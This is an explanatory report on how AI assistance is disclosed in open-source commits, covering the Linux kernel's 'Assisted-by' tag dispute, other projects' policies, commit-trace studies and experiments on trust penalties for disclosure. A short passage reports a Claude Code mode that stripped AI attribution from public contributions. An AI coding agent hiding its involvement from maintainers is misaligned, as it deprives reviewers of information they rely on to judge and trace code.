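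### An undisclosed patch in version 6.15

In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a language model had written an entire patch credited to him, including the commit message. He had reviewed and tested the patch, and it was already part of version 6.15. *Supporting kernel development with large language models* (Corbet, 2025) describes the talk for LWN, a news site that covers the kernel. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who had accepted the patch, wrote in the comments that he learned of the model's role from the article.

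The patch had also removed a performance hint, which affects where the computer stores certain data, without mentioning the removal. Rostedt missed this because he thought Levin had written the code, and he knew Levin would normally explain such a change. He said he would have read the patch more closely had he known that Levin hadn't written it. Levin missed the removal too, although he had written the programming interface that the patch used. The mistake did little or no harm.

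Levin pointed out that developers had submitted patches made by scripts for more than a decade without a special tag. Rostedt answered that developers disclose the script in the commit message, and that he also includes the script so others can check it.

### From several proposals to one rule

Two proposals followed within weeks, as Corbet (2025) describes in *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*. David Alan Gilbert suggested a "Generated-by" tag for patches made with any tool, including older tools that don't use AI. Levin preferred "Co-developed-by", a tag that normally credits a human collaborator. His proposal, *Add AI coding assistant configuration to Linux kernel* (2025), included an example that named an exact version of Anthropic's Claude. Other developers thought "Assisted-by" was a better description.

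Some didn't want the information in the commit at all. Jakub Kicinski argued that it matters only during review and that a permanent record would be free advertising for the tool's maker. Konstantin Ryabitsev wanted to put it in the cover letter, an introductory email that doesn't become part of the commit. Kees Cook also opposed a tag at first, but later accepted that it would help developers find every patch made with a particular tool.

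The 2025 Maintainers Summit, an annual meeting of about 30 senior developers, took place in Tokyo on 10 December. According to LWN's *Leading items*, Levin reported agreement that a person must answer for every patch and that contributors should disclose their tools "in some manner", though how they should do so remained undecided. Torvalds said no tag was necessary because contributors could mention the tool in the commit message text. He also thought the problems of AI-written code were still hypothetical, since the kernel contained so little of it. When the maintainer Christian Brauner asked who used language models for coding, about four people raised their hands.

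Levin submitted a written rule on 23 December, citing the consensus at the summit, and Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026, according to the file's history log. Contributors were to add a tag in this form:

`Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION [TOOL1] [TOOL2]`

The last two fields were for specialised analysis tools that don't use AI. The rule also barred AI tools from signing off, and required the person submitting a patch to review the AI's code, check that its licence was compatible, sign off and take full responsibility. A commit that followed the rule therefore included a disclosure, a certification and an acceptance of responsibility. Few of the journal statements include all three.

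The rule was less clear about whether disclosure was compulsory. It said that contributions "should" include the tag, but the kernel's general guide to submitting patches said that contributors "need to" add it and that leaving it out might impede acceptance.

A companion document in the kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, exempts spelling fixes, code completion of common patterns and mechanical changes such as renaming a variable. It covers functions written by a chatbot and commit messages that a tool wrote or translated. It suggests that contributors can be more open by listing their tools and prompts and identifying the affected parts of the patch. Maintainers may then treat the patch like any other, give it extra scrutiny or reject it outright. In an October 2025 draft, Hansen presented the guidelines as a restatement of what the community already expected.

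Torvalds (2026) wrote in January that the documentation is for "good actors", since people who send low-quality AI patches won't label them. But even contributors who labeled their patches correctly ran into a problem. According to *scripts/checkpatch* (2026), a March proposal to fix the error, the kernel's patch-checking script treated a correctly written tag as an invalid email address. The proposal carried an "Assisted-by" tag naming Claude.

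### From 31 tagged commits to 706

Corbet, who edits LWN and maintains the kernel's documentation, has published most of the available counts. The April figures come from his *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel* (2026). The June count of tagged commits comes from one of his emails, and the total comes from LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*.

| Set of commits | Total | With an "Assisted-by" tag | Share |
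|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7.0, released 12 April 2026 | 14,251 | 31 | 0.2% |
| Waiting for version 7.1, 13 April | More than 12,000 | 105 | Under 0.9% |
| 7.2-rc1, released 28 June | 13,412 | 706 | 5.3% |

The first figure understates how readily people accepted the rule, because developers had written many of the patches for version 7.0 before Torvalds merged the rule. The later rise is harder to dismiss, because the share in June was at least six times as high as among the commits waiting in April, 11 weeks earlier.

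Neither share is a compliance rate, because nobody seems to have measured how many commits involved AI help that the rule covers. If 10% of the commits in 7.2-rc1 did, about half of those carried a tag, but if 50% did, only about one in ten carried one. Corbet asked his colleagues what they thought the true figure was.

Disclosures are hard to count partly because AI also finds bugs. Torvalds said in August that reviews by AI tools accounted for many of the fixes in that month's test version, TNW reports in *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* (2026). If a person fixes a bug that AI found, the companion guidelines call for a note in the commit message, which a count of tags could miss. The tags also undercount disclosures because, as came up in July, at least one maintainer was deleting them before applying patches.

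The evidence that people weren't following the rule comes mainly from maintainers' experience. Corbet wrote in April that many contributors had clearly been leaving out required tags. In July, Corbet (2026) said one of the main reasons was that people didn't know about the rule. When he asked people who had sent him documentation patches how they had made them, they tended to admit using AI, apologise and add tags from then on. This is encouraging, but people willing to lie about using AI wouldn't show up in his account.

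The practice was therefore very rare but spreading when developers began to argue about dropping the rule. It is unknown whether the practice has kept spreading. TNW counted 615 commits in a September test version but reported that nobody had published how many of them had tags.

### The dispute of July 2026

On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants* proposed replacing the tool and model names with the single word "LLM". He complained that the kernel's history had become a free advertising platform for AI companies and asked what anyone would do with the details. He would have preferred to abolish disclosure because, he said, most people outside the core group of developers don't disclose their AI use. But he thought the shorter tag would at least show reviewers which patches to read more carefully.

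Corbet (2026) replied with two reasons for keeping the names, as he remembered them from the earlier discussions. If a court ruled against a particular model in a copyright case, developers could find the commits that might contain infringing code. They could also find the commits to check if a model turned out to be prone to a certain kind of security fault. He wouldn't guess whether either use would ever matter, but he said the project should either get serious about enforcing the rule or drop it, since a rule that everybody ignores "is less than useful".

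Developers had already debated the copyright reason at the summit. Rostedt worried that a ruling might come years after the kernel had accepted a model's code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, thought the sign-off dealt with the legal side. Dave Airlie thought any copied code in a kernel patch would probably come from the kernel itself, which does reduce the risk. But the sign-off only shows who vouched for a patch and doesn't help anyone find other patches with the same problem.

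Missing tags also weaken Corbet's copyright reason for keeping model names more than his security reason. After a copyright ruling, developers would need to find every affected commit. But they may need only a reasonable sample of a model's work to notice that it tends to make a certain security mistake, and they could then search all the code for that mistake.

On 2 July, Jeff Layton proposed deleting the disclosure requirement from both documents, arguing that the data was unreliable and that nobody had a clear purpose for it. Kroah-Hartman objected that the tags were already useful for many patches in his parts of the kernel. He wanted only a signal that someone had used a language model, and said contributors could make up a name for the model as far as he was concerned. Lorenzo Stoakes (2026) joined the exchange and agreed that the tags were useful even if very incomplete. In another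 reply, he added that maintainers would find it far harder to enforce anything without a written rule to point to.

Vlastimil Babka argued in a thread with Stoakes that enforcement was impossible, because a contributor can deny using AI and even strong signs of it aren't proof. He wanted to drop the tag and give maintainers more freedom to put off patches that look like careless AI work. Laurent Pinchart replied that contributors who hide their AI use will lose some of the maintainers' trust. Babka's argument applies better to people who are determined to lie than to the contributors Corbet described, who began adding tags once somebody told them to.

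### Recording what the AI did

Several developers cared much more about how a contributor had used AI than about which model they had used. Without a tag, Hildenbrand (2026) was "clueless" about whether and how the contributor had used AI, and even with a tag he couldn't tell how. The same tag could cover an AI translation of the commit message, which needs little extra checking, and an AI-written algorithm, which may need a lot.

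One suggestion was to add a comment after the tag. The examples, which Maiolino (2026) quotes, ranged from translating the commit message to writing everything for a contributor who had "no clue" what the patch did. Stoakes wanted contributors to estimate how much of the patch AI had generated, however roughly. Ryabitsev had already tried a compact version in another project:

`Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`

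He reported that it was easy to get an AI agent to fill in the brackets. His format avoids naming a company and gives the reviewer something to act on, so it addresses both Brauner's and Hildenbrand's complaints. It wouldn't help with either of Corbet's reasons, because it wouldn't distinguish one model's commits from another's.

Brauner opposed a more detailed tag for the whole kernel because he doubted that anyone would enforce it consistently. He suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rules, and he asked why information for reviewers should stay in Git's permanent history of the code. Pinchart, too, preferred to put it in the cover letter or in a part of the email that Git leaves out of the commit. A later investigator would then have to find the original email in the mailing-list archive.

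### "Assisted-by: LLM"

The shorter tag was the one change nearly everyone could accept. On 22 July, Brauner told Corbet to reword the proposal and resend it, and Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* did so the same day. Corbet was nervous about applying it because he didn't think it was his role to set such policy. He asked the kernel's Technical Advisory Board, where the original document came from, whether it agreed. He also asked whether the change would persuade maintainers to stop deleting the tags. Hildenbrand and Mauro Carvalho Chehab approved the patch, and Ryabitsev postponed his more detailed format.

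By August the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* contained the new form, `Assisted-by: LLM`, and in September TNW described it as the current rule. The tag can still include the names of conventional analysis tools, so a commit can identify the program that checked the code but not the model that wrote it. The documentation also directs AI assistants to add the tag themselves when they fix a bug.

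Reviewers lost little, because they still get Kroah-Hartman's signal. The change matters more to anyone who later needs to find one model's work. They can still list the commits that disclose AI use, but they can't use the tag to narrow that list to one model. Older commits keep their model names, so the kernel has a partial record of models from roughly the first half of 2026. Contributors may still name a model in the commit message, as the companion guidelines suggest, but searching free text is less reliable than searching for a standard tag.

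### Kubernetes and systemd

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, moved disclosure from the commit to the pull request, the GitHub page where reviewers discuss a proposed change. Under the policy announced in April 2026 by Cosgrove, in *[ANNOUNCEMENT] Updates to the AI usage policy*, contributors must disclose AI use in the pull request's description. They may not list an AI tool as a co-author or use "assisted-by" and similar trailers.

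The Kubernetes Steering Committee gave two reasons for its ban. The first is that every author must sign a contributor licence agreement, which an AI tool can't do, so it can't be a co-author. The second resembles Brauner's reason. A company could use a trailer in an accepted change to advertise that Kubernetes endorses its paid product, and the committee said this had already begun to happen. The licence argument doesn't apply to "assisted-by", which doesn't claim authorship, so the ban on that trailer depends on the marketing concern.

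According to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026), a sentence saying that generative AI helped write part of the pull request is enough disclosure. This gives reviewers roughly as much information as the kernel's new tag. But the sentence stays on GitHub, so someone with only a copy of the code and its history won't see it.

Brauner had earlier persuaded the project behind systemd, the software that starts and manages services on many Linux computers, to adopt a different policy. The text Maiolino quotes does not require contributors to disclose AI use. It treats AI like any traditional tool and forbids crediting it in a way that suggests ownership of the contribution. Contributors must do the thinking and planning before they use AI for the "grunt work", and those who can't explain their code may lose the right to contribute.

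| Policy | Disclosure | Place | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux, February 2026 | Expected | Commit message | Tool and model version |
| Linux, August 2026 | Expected | Commit message | "LLM" |
| Kubernetes | Required | Pull request description | A general statement is enough |
| systemd | No stated duty | None | No credit that suggests ownership |

Under the systemd policy, a maintainer tests a contributor's understanding by asking questions. This can work well during review, but it is much less useful years later if the contributor has left, because the commit history may contain no sign that AI was involved.

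### What 281 projects ask for

The best overview of such policies is a September 2026 survey by Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*. They searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub, found AI policies for contributors in 245, and added those of 36 well-known projects and organisations, including the Linux kernel. They divided the 281 policies among themselves and classified each by hand. Two of the researchers independently classified a sample of 30 and agreed on 90% of the labels.

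Of the policies, 137 (48.8%) require disclosure, 131 don't mention it, and 13 state that it isn't required. The Python project, for example, appreciates disclosure but doesn't require it. The 48.8% is a share of policies, not projects. Even if all 137 disclosure rules came from the 2,000 popular repositories, fewer than 7% of those repositories would have one. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the search covered only certain files and could have missed rules on a project's website.

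Hora and colleagues found 68 policies that, like Kubernetes', specify the pull request description as the place for disclosure, and 28 that specify the commit message. A few, including the policy of the file-sharing project Nextcloud, require both, so that reviewers see the disclosure and it stays in the code's history.

The kernel's original requirement to give a model version was unusual. Only nine policies ask for one, compared with 40 that ask for the tool's name and 56 that ask for a description of how the contributor used AI. RustPython, a version of the Python language, still requires the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" trailer and forbids the "Co-authored-by" trailer that some coding tools add by default. The Requests software library tells contributors to remove any trailer that credits AI as a co-author. Someone who contributes to several projects can therefore break one project's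 rule by following another's.

Hora and colleagues studied what the policies require, not whether contributors comply. They also tracked changes to 92 separate AI policy files, 84 of them created in 2026. About half of the 92 had changed since their creation. Of the 31 revisions with a clear explanation, seven concerned disclosure, and most of those asked for it or made the request more explicit. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that other projects were generally cutting back their rules as the kernel did. Debian, a large Linux distribution, did choose a looser approach. Its developers voted in August 2026 to accept AI-assisted contributions and leave disclosure optional, according to TNW.

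## Coding tools: how default settings decide what the record shows

Rules like the Linux kernel's tell contributors what to write about AI, but often the coding tool writes the disclosure. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs tests and prepares commits with little human input, may also write the commit message and add a line crediting the product, while other tools add nothing. Two developers who use AI equally and are equally willing to disclose it can therefore leave very different records, depending on which product they use and whether they changed its settings.

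A line that a tool adds isn't quite a disclosure by the person responsible for the work. A developer who reads the line and leaves it in has in effect adopted it, but the record looks the same when a developer never noticed the line and so never decided to disclose anything. An investigator can use the line in both cases. But someone studying whether programmers are coming to see disclosure as a norm can't tell which developers chose to disclose and which just left a setting unchanged.

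### The traces agents leave

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for AI agents in World of Code, an index of more than 180 million code repositories. They looked for four kinds of trace:

| Trace | Example | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | OpenHands commits under its own name and email address | The agent made this commit |
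| Text in the commit message | "Generated by Replit", or a trailer naming Claude as co-author | The agent took part in this commit |
| A suffix on the developer's name | "(aider)" after the author's name | The developer used Aider for this commit |
| A configuration file | A file of instructions for GitHub Copilot | Someone set up the tool for this project |

An agent's own user account is the most reliable trace. Khosravani and Mockus checked 184 commits found this way, and all had been correctly identified. The name suffix is easy to overlook, but they used it to find 355 developers and 25,215 commits made with Aider. Only four projects in the same data had an Aider configuration file, so a search for those files would have missed nearly all of this work.

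Configuration files show that a project prepared for a tool, but not which changes the tool made, if any. In data from December 2025 to April 2026, 21,078 projects had a configuration file for Claude, and 64% of them also had at least one commit credited to Claude. In the rest, developers may have set up the tool and not used it, or used it without leaving a trace in the commits.

### 850,157 commits or 28,154

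The count for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, depends heavily on which trace is searched for. In the October 2025 edition of the index, a search for Claude's account found 28,154 commits. When Khosravani and Mockus also searched the commit messages, the total rose to 850,157. The account search, which they say most adoption studies rely on, had found 3.3% of that total. In the next edition, it found 4.0%.

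They call the larger figure a lower bound because it leaves out every commit in which Claude Code left no trace. However, it also includes some false matches. When they checked 80 message matches from the October 2025 data, covering several agents, only 75% were correct. If the same error rate applied to the whole Claude Code total, about 640,000 commits would remain, still some 23 times what the account search found. The gap is therefore real, even though the exact total is doubtful.

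The hand check also suggests that agents usually write these credits themselves. Khosravani and Mockus judged that the agent had written or formatted the whole commit in 139 of 146 genuine matches from both editions. In the other seven, they judged that a person had written the commit and credited an agent as co-author.

Some of the most widely used tools hardly appear in commits. In the December 2024 data, 92,276 projects had a configuration file for Copilot, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits. The code editor Cursor had configuration files in 28,909 projects and Windsurf, another editor, had them in 3,601, but the search found no commits credited to either. Developers who use these tools commit the code under their own names, and nothing in the commit history distinguishes it from code they typed themselves.

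Copilot also comes as an autonomous agent whose commits carry its own identity. By late 2025 the index contained 1,127,201 of these commits, more than for any other agent. Copilot is therefore either the most visible tool or one of the least visible, depending on which version a developer uses. Differences in honesty between the two groups of users can't easily explain this.

Traces can also disappear after the tool has made them. AIDev, a separate collection of pull requests, contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, while Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits. They attribute the difference to "squash" merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit and drops the agent's credit. The pattern is reversed for Claude Code, which has hundreds of thousands of commits in their data but only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev. These differences are too large to be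 explained by the different periods the two collections cover.

An auditor who checked only pull requests or only commits would also get a misleading picture of what AI does. Devin, another coding agent, leaves traces in both. New features made up 45% of its pull requests that had a recognisable type but only 21% of its commits, while bug fixes made up 27% of those pull requests and 46% of the commits. The samples come from different projects, which may explain part of the difference.

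Khosravani and Mockus propose a standard line for AI attribution in commits, modelled on "Signed-off-by". It would remove the need to search for a different phrase for each product. It wouldn't help with tools that add no line or with projects whose merge method removes it. Kernel developers' experience also shows that agreeing on what the line should say can be difficult.

### A rise that one tool may explain

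*The AI Attribution Paradox* (Kraishan, 2025) examines how developers word their references to AI. Kraishan searched GitHub for commit messages from 2023 to 2025 that contained the names of AI tools or phrases such as "AI generated", and analysed 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories. A program sorted the messages by wording and classed 29.5% as explicit attribution, meaning the message credited AI with producing or helping to produce the work. Most of the others only mentioned a tool.

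| Period | Share with explicit attribution |
|---|---|
| First half of 2024 | 0–2% |
| July 2025 | 6.0% |
| September 2025 | 58.9% |
| November 2025 | 39.5% |

These figures are not compliance rates, because Kraishan chose the commits for containing AI-related words. The sample leaves out commits where developers used AI and didn't mention it, and it includes many that may have involved no AI help. For example, the message "Add Copilot support" describes a feature of the software, and a person could have written all the code for that feature.

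The fall from 58.9% to 39.5% is therefore weak evidence that disclosure declined in the autumn of 2025. The share would fall if more projects added AI features and mentioned them in their commit messages, even if every developer who had been crediting AI kept doing so. GitHub also returns at most 1,000 results per search term, so the sample for popular tools depends partly on which commits the search returned.

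The mix of tools matters even more. Commits that mentioned Claude credited it explicitly 80.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for Copilot. By these figures, credits to Claude made up about 71% of explicit credits in the sample, and the explicit credit rate for the other tools combined was about 12%.

If the rates for Claude and for everything else had stayed at 80.5% and 12%, the overall share would have been about 59% in a month when Claude made up 68% of the sampled commits, and about 40% in a month when it made up 40%. A change in the mix of tools could therefore explain the entire autumn fall, without any developer becoming more or less open. The mix can't explain everything, because Copilot's rate rose from zero in early 2024 to 7.4% by late 2025. But Kraishan found no clear trend in Claude's rate and lists the growing use of Claude among the likely reasons for the overall increase.

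Kraishan attributes the difference between tools mainly to culture. In this interpretation, Anthropic's emphasis on transparency encouraged Claude users to credit the tool clearly, while Copilot users came to see its suggestions as an ordinary part of the editor. Developers word their disclosures to balance openness against the risk of extra scrutiny.

A simpler explanation is that some tools add the credit automatically and others don't. The census found the same few standard phrases in hundreds of thousands of commits, and one would expect more variety if people had chosen their own words. Culture may still affect whether a developer keeps the line. Kraishan's data can't separate the two explanations, because they don't show whether the developer or the tool wrote each message.

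The upward trend in the census is also hard to interpret. Khosravani and Mockus found that, in projects with at least one commit credited to AI, the share of such commits, excluding bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Developers may have used AI more, or they may have switched from tools that leave no trace to tools that do.

### One maintainer and 1,107 commits

In a single project, one person's habits can affect the disclosure record as much as a popular tool affects it across GitHub. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, counted disclosures in 11 quantum computing projects and eight other scientific projects written in Python. In one project, half of the commits from the first nine months of 2026 disclosed AI use. One maintainer made 1,107 of the 1,145 commits with disclosures in that project's available history.

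That maintainer may have added the lines deliberately or let a tool add them. Either way, the project's 50% rate is weak evidence of what its other contributors do, since together they made only 38 of the disclosing commits. If the maintainer left the project or switched to a tool that adds no credit, the rate could collapse even if no one else changed their behavior. Someone looking only at the project's yearly totals might then conclude that its disclosure norm had weakened.

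The median project disclosed AI assistance in a far smaller share of its commits. In the first nine months of 2026, that share was 0.57% for the quantum projects and 1.54% for the others. Li and colleagues counted only attribution lines in commits, so these figures leave out AI use that developers described in ordinary sentences.

In pull requests, where the researchers searched the whole text, the median disclosure rate was 0.43% for the 11 quantum projects and 4.56% for the eight other scientific projects, even though all eight used a pull request form with a question about AI. Three of the quantum projects used such a form. The question may have increased disclosure, but the projects differed in many other ways, and the rates varied more within each group than between the groups.

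### Visual Studio Code changes its default

The best way to distinguish the effect of a developer's choice from that of a tool's setting would be to change the setting and see how the record changes. Microsoft made such a change in the spring of 2026 in Visual Studio Code, a widely used code editor that includes Copilot.

*February 2026 (version 1.110)* (2026), the Visual Studio Code release notes published in early March, describes a new option to credit AI as a co-author of commits. The option was off by default. Developers could turn it on only for code from Copilot's chat and agent features, or for all AI-generated code, including inline completions, the suggestions that appear as a person types. It applied only to commits made inside the editor.

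According to the Linux news site It's FOSS, Microsoft product manager Courtney Webster proposed making the broadest version the default in April, and a colleague, Dmitriy Vasyura, approved the change on 16 April. It apparently reached users six days later with the next release, but Microsoft's highlights for Visual Studio Code (2026) 1.117 did not include it. A week after that release, Microsoft announced in the notes for Visual Studio Code (2026) 1.118 that the editor would credit Copilot by default for chat and agent work. Version 1.119 switched the default back to off, but the notes for Visual Studio Code (2026) 1.119 do not include that change.

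| Version | Release date | Default for crediting Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| 1.110 | 4 March 2026 | Off |
| 1.117 | 22 April 2026 | On for all AI-generated code |
| 1.118 | 29 April 2026 | On for chat and agent work |
| 1.119 | 6 May 2026 | Off |

Many users objected to the lack of notice. heise online's *WTF* describes people who deleted the Copilot line from their commit message, then found it there again after publishing. It's FOSS reports that Vasyura later apologised and said that customers expected such a feature and that similar tools already had it.

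There are reasonable arguments for both defaults. If the credit is off, most people will never turn it on, and the history won't identify much of the AI-written code. The broadest setting lists Copilot as a co-author even of commits in which it may only have finished a line the developer had begun. This overstates what AI did and makes it harder to find the commits that deserve a closer look. The version 1.118 default was a sensible compromise, because chat and agent work is more likely to involve substantial AI-written code. But contributors to projects such as Kubernetes, which forbid listing AI as a co-author, could have broken that rule just by accepting an update.

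For about two weeks, then, a commit made in Visual Studio Code could gain or lose a credit depending on which version was installed. A researcher counting Copilot credits might find a jump in late April and a drop in May, and mistake both for changes in developers' attitudes. The timing would be blurred because Microsoft rolls out updates gradually and some developers had chosen their own setting. An investigator can't conclude much from a missing credit on a commit from those weeks without knowing which version the developer was running, how it was configured, and whether the developer made the commit inside the editor.

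Microsoft was also adding much more detailed records at this time. Version 1.118 included an experimental feature that stores the developer's conversations with Copilot, along with the files it touched, in a local database. Version 1.119 could send a trace of each agent session, including the model used, to a monitoring system. Both features were optional, and the records stay with the developer or employer, so a maintainer who receives the code doesn't see them unless someone passes them on.

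### The attribution mode in Claude Code

Claude Code accounts for many of the visible credits, but it also had a mode that removed AI attribution from Anthropic employees' contributions to public projects. The mode was in source code that became public in March 2026.

One reading is that the mode protected confidential information, since an agent working inside a company may know internal names and could put them in a public commit message. The other is that it concealed AI authorship from maintainers who would have wanted to know. Both can be true, because removing all attribution has both effects, whatever the company intended.

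Confidentiality is a good reason to remove internal names, but it doesn't explain removing every sign that AI took part. A general line such as the kernel's "Assisted-by: LLM" would reveal nothing confidential. The mode's existence doesn't show how often employees used it, or whether they disclosed their use of AI elsewhere, such as in a pull request description. If a project required disclosure, they would have had to add it themselves.

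## Why people do not disclose: penalties, incentives and unclear thresholds

Default settings explain why many commits don't credit AI, but not why about 94% of submissions to the BMJ journals disclosed no AI use although the form asked about it. Some of those authors had not used AI, but others may have feared for their reputation, expected nobody to find out, or decided that their use didn't count. He and Bu also found low disclosure rates in their own study. According to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026), they suggested that authors may be unsure which uses they have to declare, and may worry that an admission would cast doubt on their originality or bias reviewers against them. He and Bu did not test either idea, but several experiments have measured the penalties for disclosure.

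### What disclosure costs in trust

Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, and in every one people lost trust in someone who disclosed using AI. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) gives three examples. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned the professor used AI for grading, investors' trust in a firm fell by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as a note that AI had only proofread the work, did not prevent the loss. Trust fell most when a third party exposed the AI use.

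In a follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann (2026) investigated why this happens by showing 94 people a dismissal letter from a warehouse manager. Half saw that the manager had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the others saw only a loading symbol. Average trust was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it, a difference of 0.46 times the typical spread of individual ratings (d = 0.46). With so few participants, the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice as large, although a replication showed the same pattern. The ratings suggest that participants found the manager's way of working unusual, and therefore thought him less committed and less authentic. People also expect a manager to write a dismissal letter personally, so the result may not apply to a spreadsheet.

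The loss was smaller for news. Toff and Simon, in *Or they could just not use it?*, had 1,483 Americans read one of three AI-generated articles attributed to an invented news organisation. The articles were about the film *Barbie*, a summit of world leaders or the investigation of Hunter Biden. Readers who saw an AI label rated the organisation's trustworthiness at 5.5 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 5.9 for those who did not (d of about 0.17). They did not find the articles any less accurate or fair. The label lowered trust only slightly when the article also listed its sources, and most of the loss came from people who already trusted the news and knew how journalists work.

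More than 80% of the same participants wanted news organisations to tell readers when they use AI. A publisher that discloses its use of AI, as most readers want, therefore loses some of their trust.

The penalty can be much larger when AI did all the work. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, asked 647 Americans to judge the sender of an email, such as a thank-you note from a friend or a job application. Participants who learned that the sender had generated the whole message with a chatbot and changed nothing formed a far worse impression than those who learned that the sender had written it word by word (d = 1.69).

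### What it costs in professional reputation

People seem to know that disclosing AI use carries a risk. In *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) report four experiments with 4,439 participants. They found that people who use AI at work expect others to think them less competent and less motivated, and that others do judge them that way.

Programmers who use AI can be judged less competent even when their code is rated about the same. Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, showed 1,026 engineers the same piece of Python code and varied only whether its author had supposedly used AI. Dataconomy's *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools* (2025) reports that the average rating of the author's competence fell from 6.80 to 6.18 on an 11-point scale (d = 0.31), while ratings of the code did not differ significantly.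 The drop was 0.83 points for female authors and 0.41 for male authors, so a rule that makes everyone disclose could harm women more.

A later experiment at Microsoft found no penalty. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 of the company's engineers review four pieces of code each. The commit message stated whether the author had used AI, and the page showed the author's job title. The AI statement had no detectable effect on ratings of competence (d = 0.07), and the estimate was precise enough to exclude an effect as large as the one Acar and colleagues found. A junior title did lower the ratings of both the author and the code.

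The researchers did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI statement, so some of the Microsoft engineers may have missed it. Others did notice it, since reviewers brought up AI in 28 of 238 comments on code with the statement and in 7 of 236 on code without it. Microsoft sells AI coding tools and employs most of the researchers, so a replication elsewhere would be valuable.

| Who judged | What they judged | Loss from AI use (d) |
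|---|---|---|
| 647 Americans | Sender of a wholly AI-written email | 1.69 |
| 94 online participants | Trust in a manager who drafted a dismissal with ChatGPT | 0.46 |
| 1,026 engineers | Competence of a programmer | 0.31 |
| 1,483 Americans | Trust in a news organisation | About 0.17 |
| 447 Microsoft engineers | Competence of a programmer | 0.07, not distinguishable from zero |

A more detailed disclosure can reduce the penalty. In a crowdfunding experiment, *How to Disclose?* (2026) found that heavy use of AI made a project's creator seem less competent, but that a more explicit disclosure made the creator seem more competent and people more willing to contribute. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment in which readers of research abstracts speculated about where the text came from when they saw no statement about AI. A disclosure ended the speculation and raised trust. *Disclosure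 Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) found no bias against papers that disclosed AI assistance, but every AI reviewer it tested marked down papers that disclosed that AI had done all the work.

A vague statement may be the worst choice for someone who used AI lightly, because it lets readers imagine much heavier use. Yet in interviews for *AI Disclosure with DAISY*, one researcher said they would "keep it high level" and another would mention AI only if the use was substantial, because they worried about how readers would react.

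### Why surveys of concealment are hard to trust

Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers in which the possible reasons for not disclosing AI use included judging one's own use appropriate and feeling that AI use had become normal. Fear may matter more at work. Fuqua School of Business' *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?* reports that the penalty measured by Reif and colleagues can lead employees to hide their AI use altogether.

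Someone who is ashamed of using AI may be no more willing to admit it to a researcher than to a colleague, and admitting concealment means admitting both that they used AI and that they hid it. This is one explanation for the 30-point gap that *Underreporting of AI use* found between students' reports of their own AI use and their reports of their peers' use. Alex Kale, one of its researchers, told KQED that students don't want their peers to think they can't do the work or are dishonest.

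The students may instead have overestimated how much their peers use AI. Zhu and Molnar's participants underestimated other people's use. On average they guessed that 42% of Americans had ever used a chatbot to write or edit a message to someone, although 46% of the participants had done so in the previous two weeks. If students also underestimate their peers' use, the gap in their answers is more likely to reflect shame, but students may differ from paid survey participants.

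In some workplaces, people may instead overstate their AI use. An interviewer for Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI* suggested that employees may do this if their employer wants them to use AI, and Alex Imas, another of the researchers, agreed that the context matters. Neither understatement nor overstatement is simple to correct. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of misreporting in surveys, warns that techniques meant to encourage honesty can confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive.

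### When disclosure pays

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an author who discloses AI use loses 5 units of reputation, and one who hides it loses 50 if caught. If the chance of being caught is 10%, hiding it loses 5 units on average, the same as disclosing, so disclosure is the better choice only above 10%. In general, disclosure is better when the chance of being caught exceeds the loss from disclosing divided by the penalty for being caught. If the chance were only 2%, the penalty would have to exceed 250 units, or the loss from disclosing would have to fall below 1.

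People who hide their AI use risk more than official penalties, because exposure by someone else damages trust more than an admission does. The deterrent is usually weak because discovery is unlikely. Courts have mostly discovered undisclosed AI use through errors such as invented citations, so a lawyer who checks every citation is hard to catch and has the least to gain from disclosing. The Federal Court of Canada's promise not to hold a declaration of AI use against anyone only partly removes the disincentive to disclose.

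Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, work out a more detailed version for platforms such as YouTube. In their model, a creator who uses AI can label the work or hide the fact. The work is worth v to viewers who don't know about the AI, but only a fraction f of that if it carries a label. The platform detects hidden AI use with probability β. A creator who is caught pays a penalty p and also loses some of the viewers' trust, which multiplies the value of the labelled work by a further fraction k. Leaving out the costs that are the same either way, disclosure pays if

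fv > β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v

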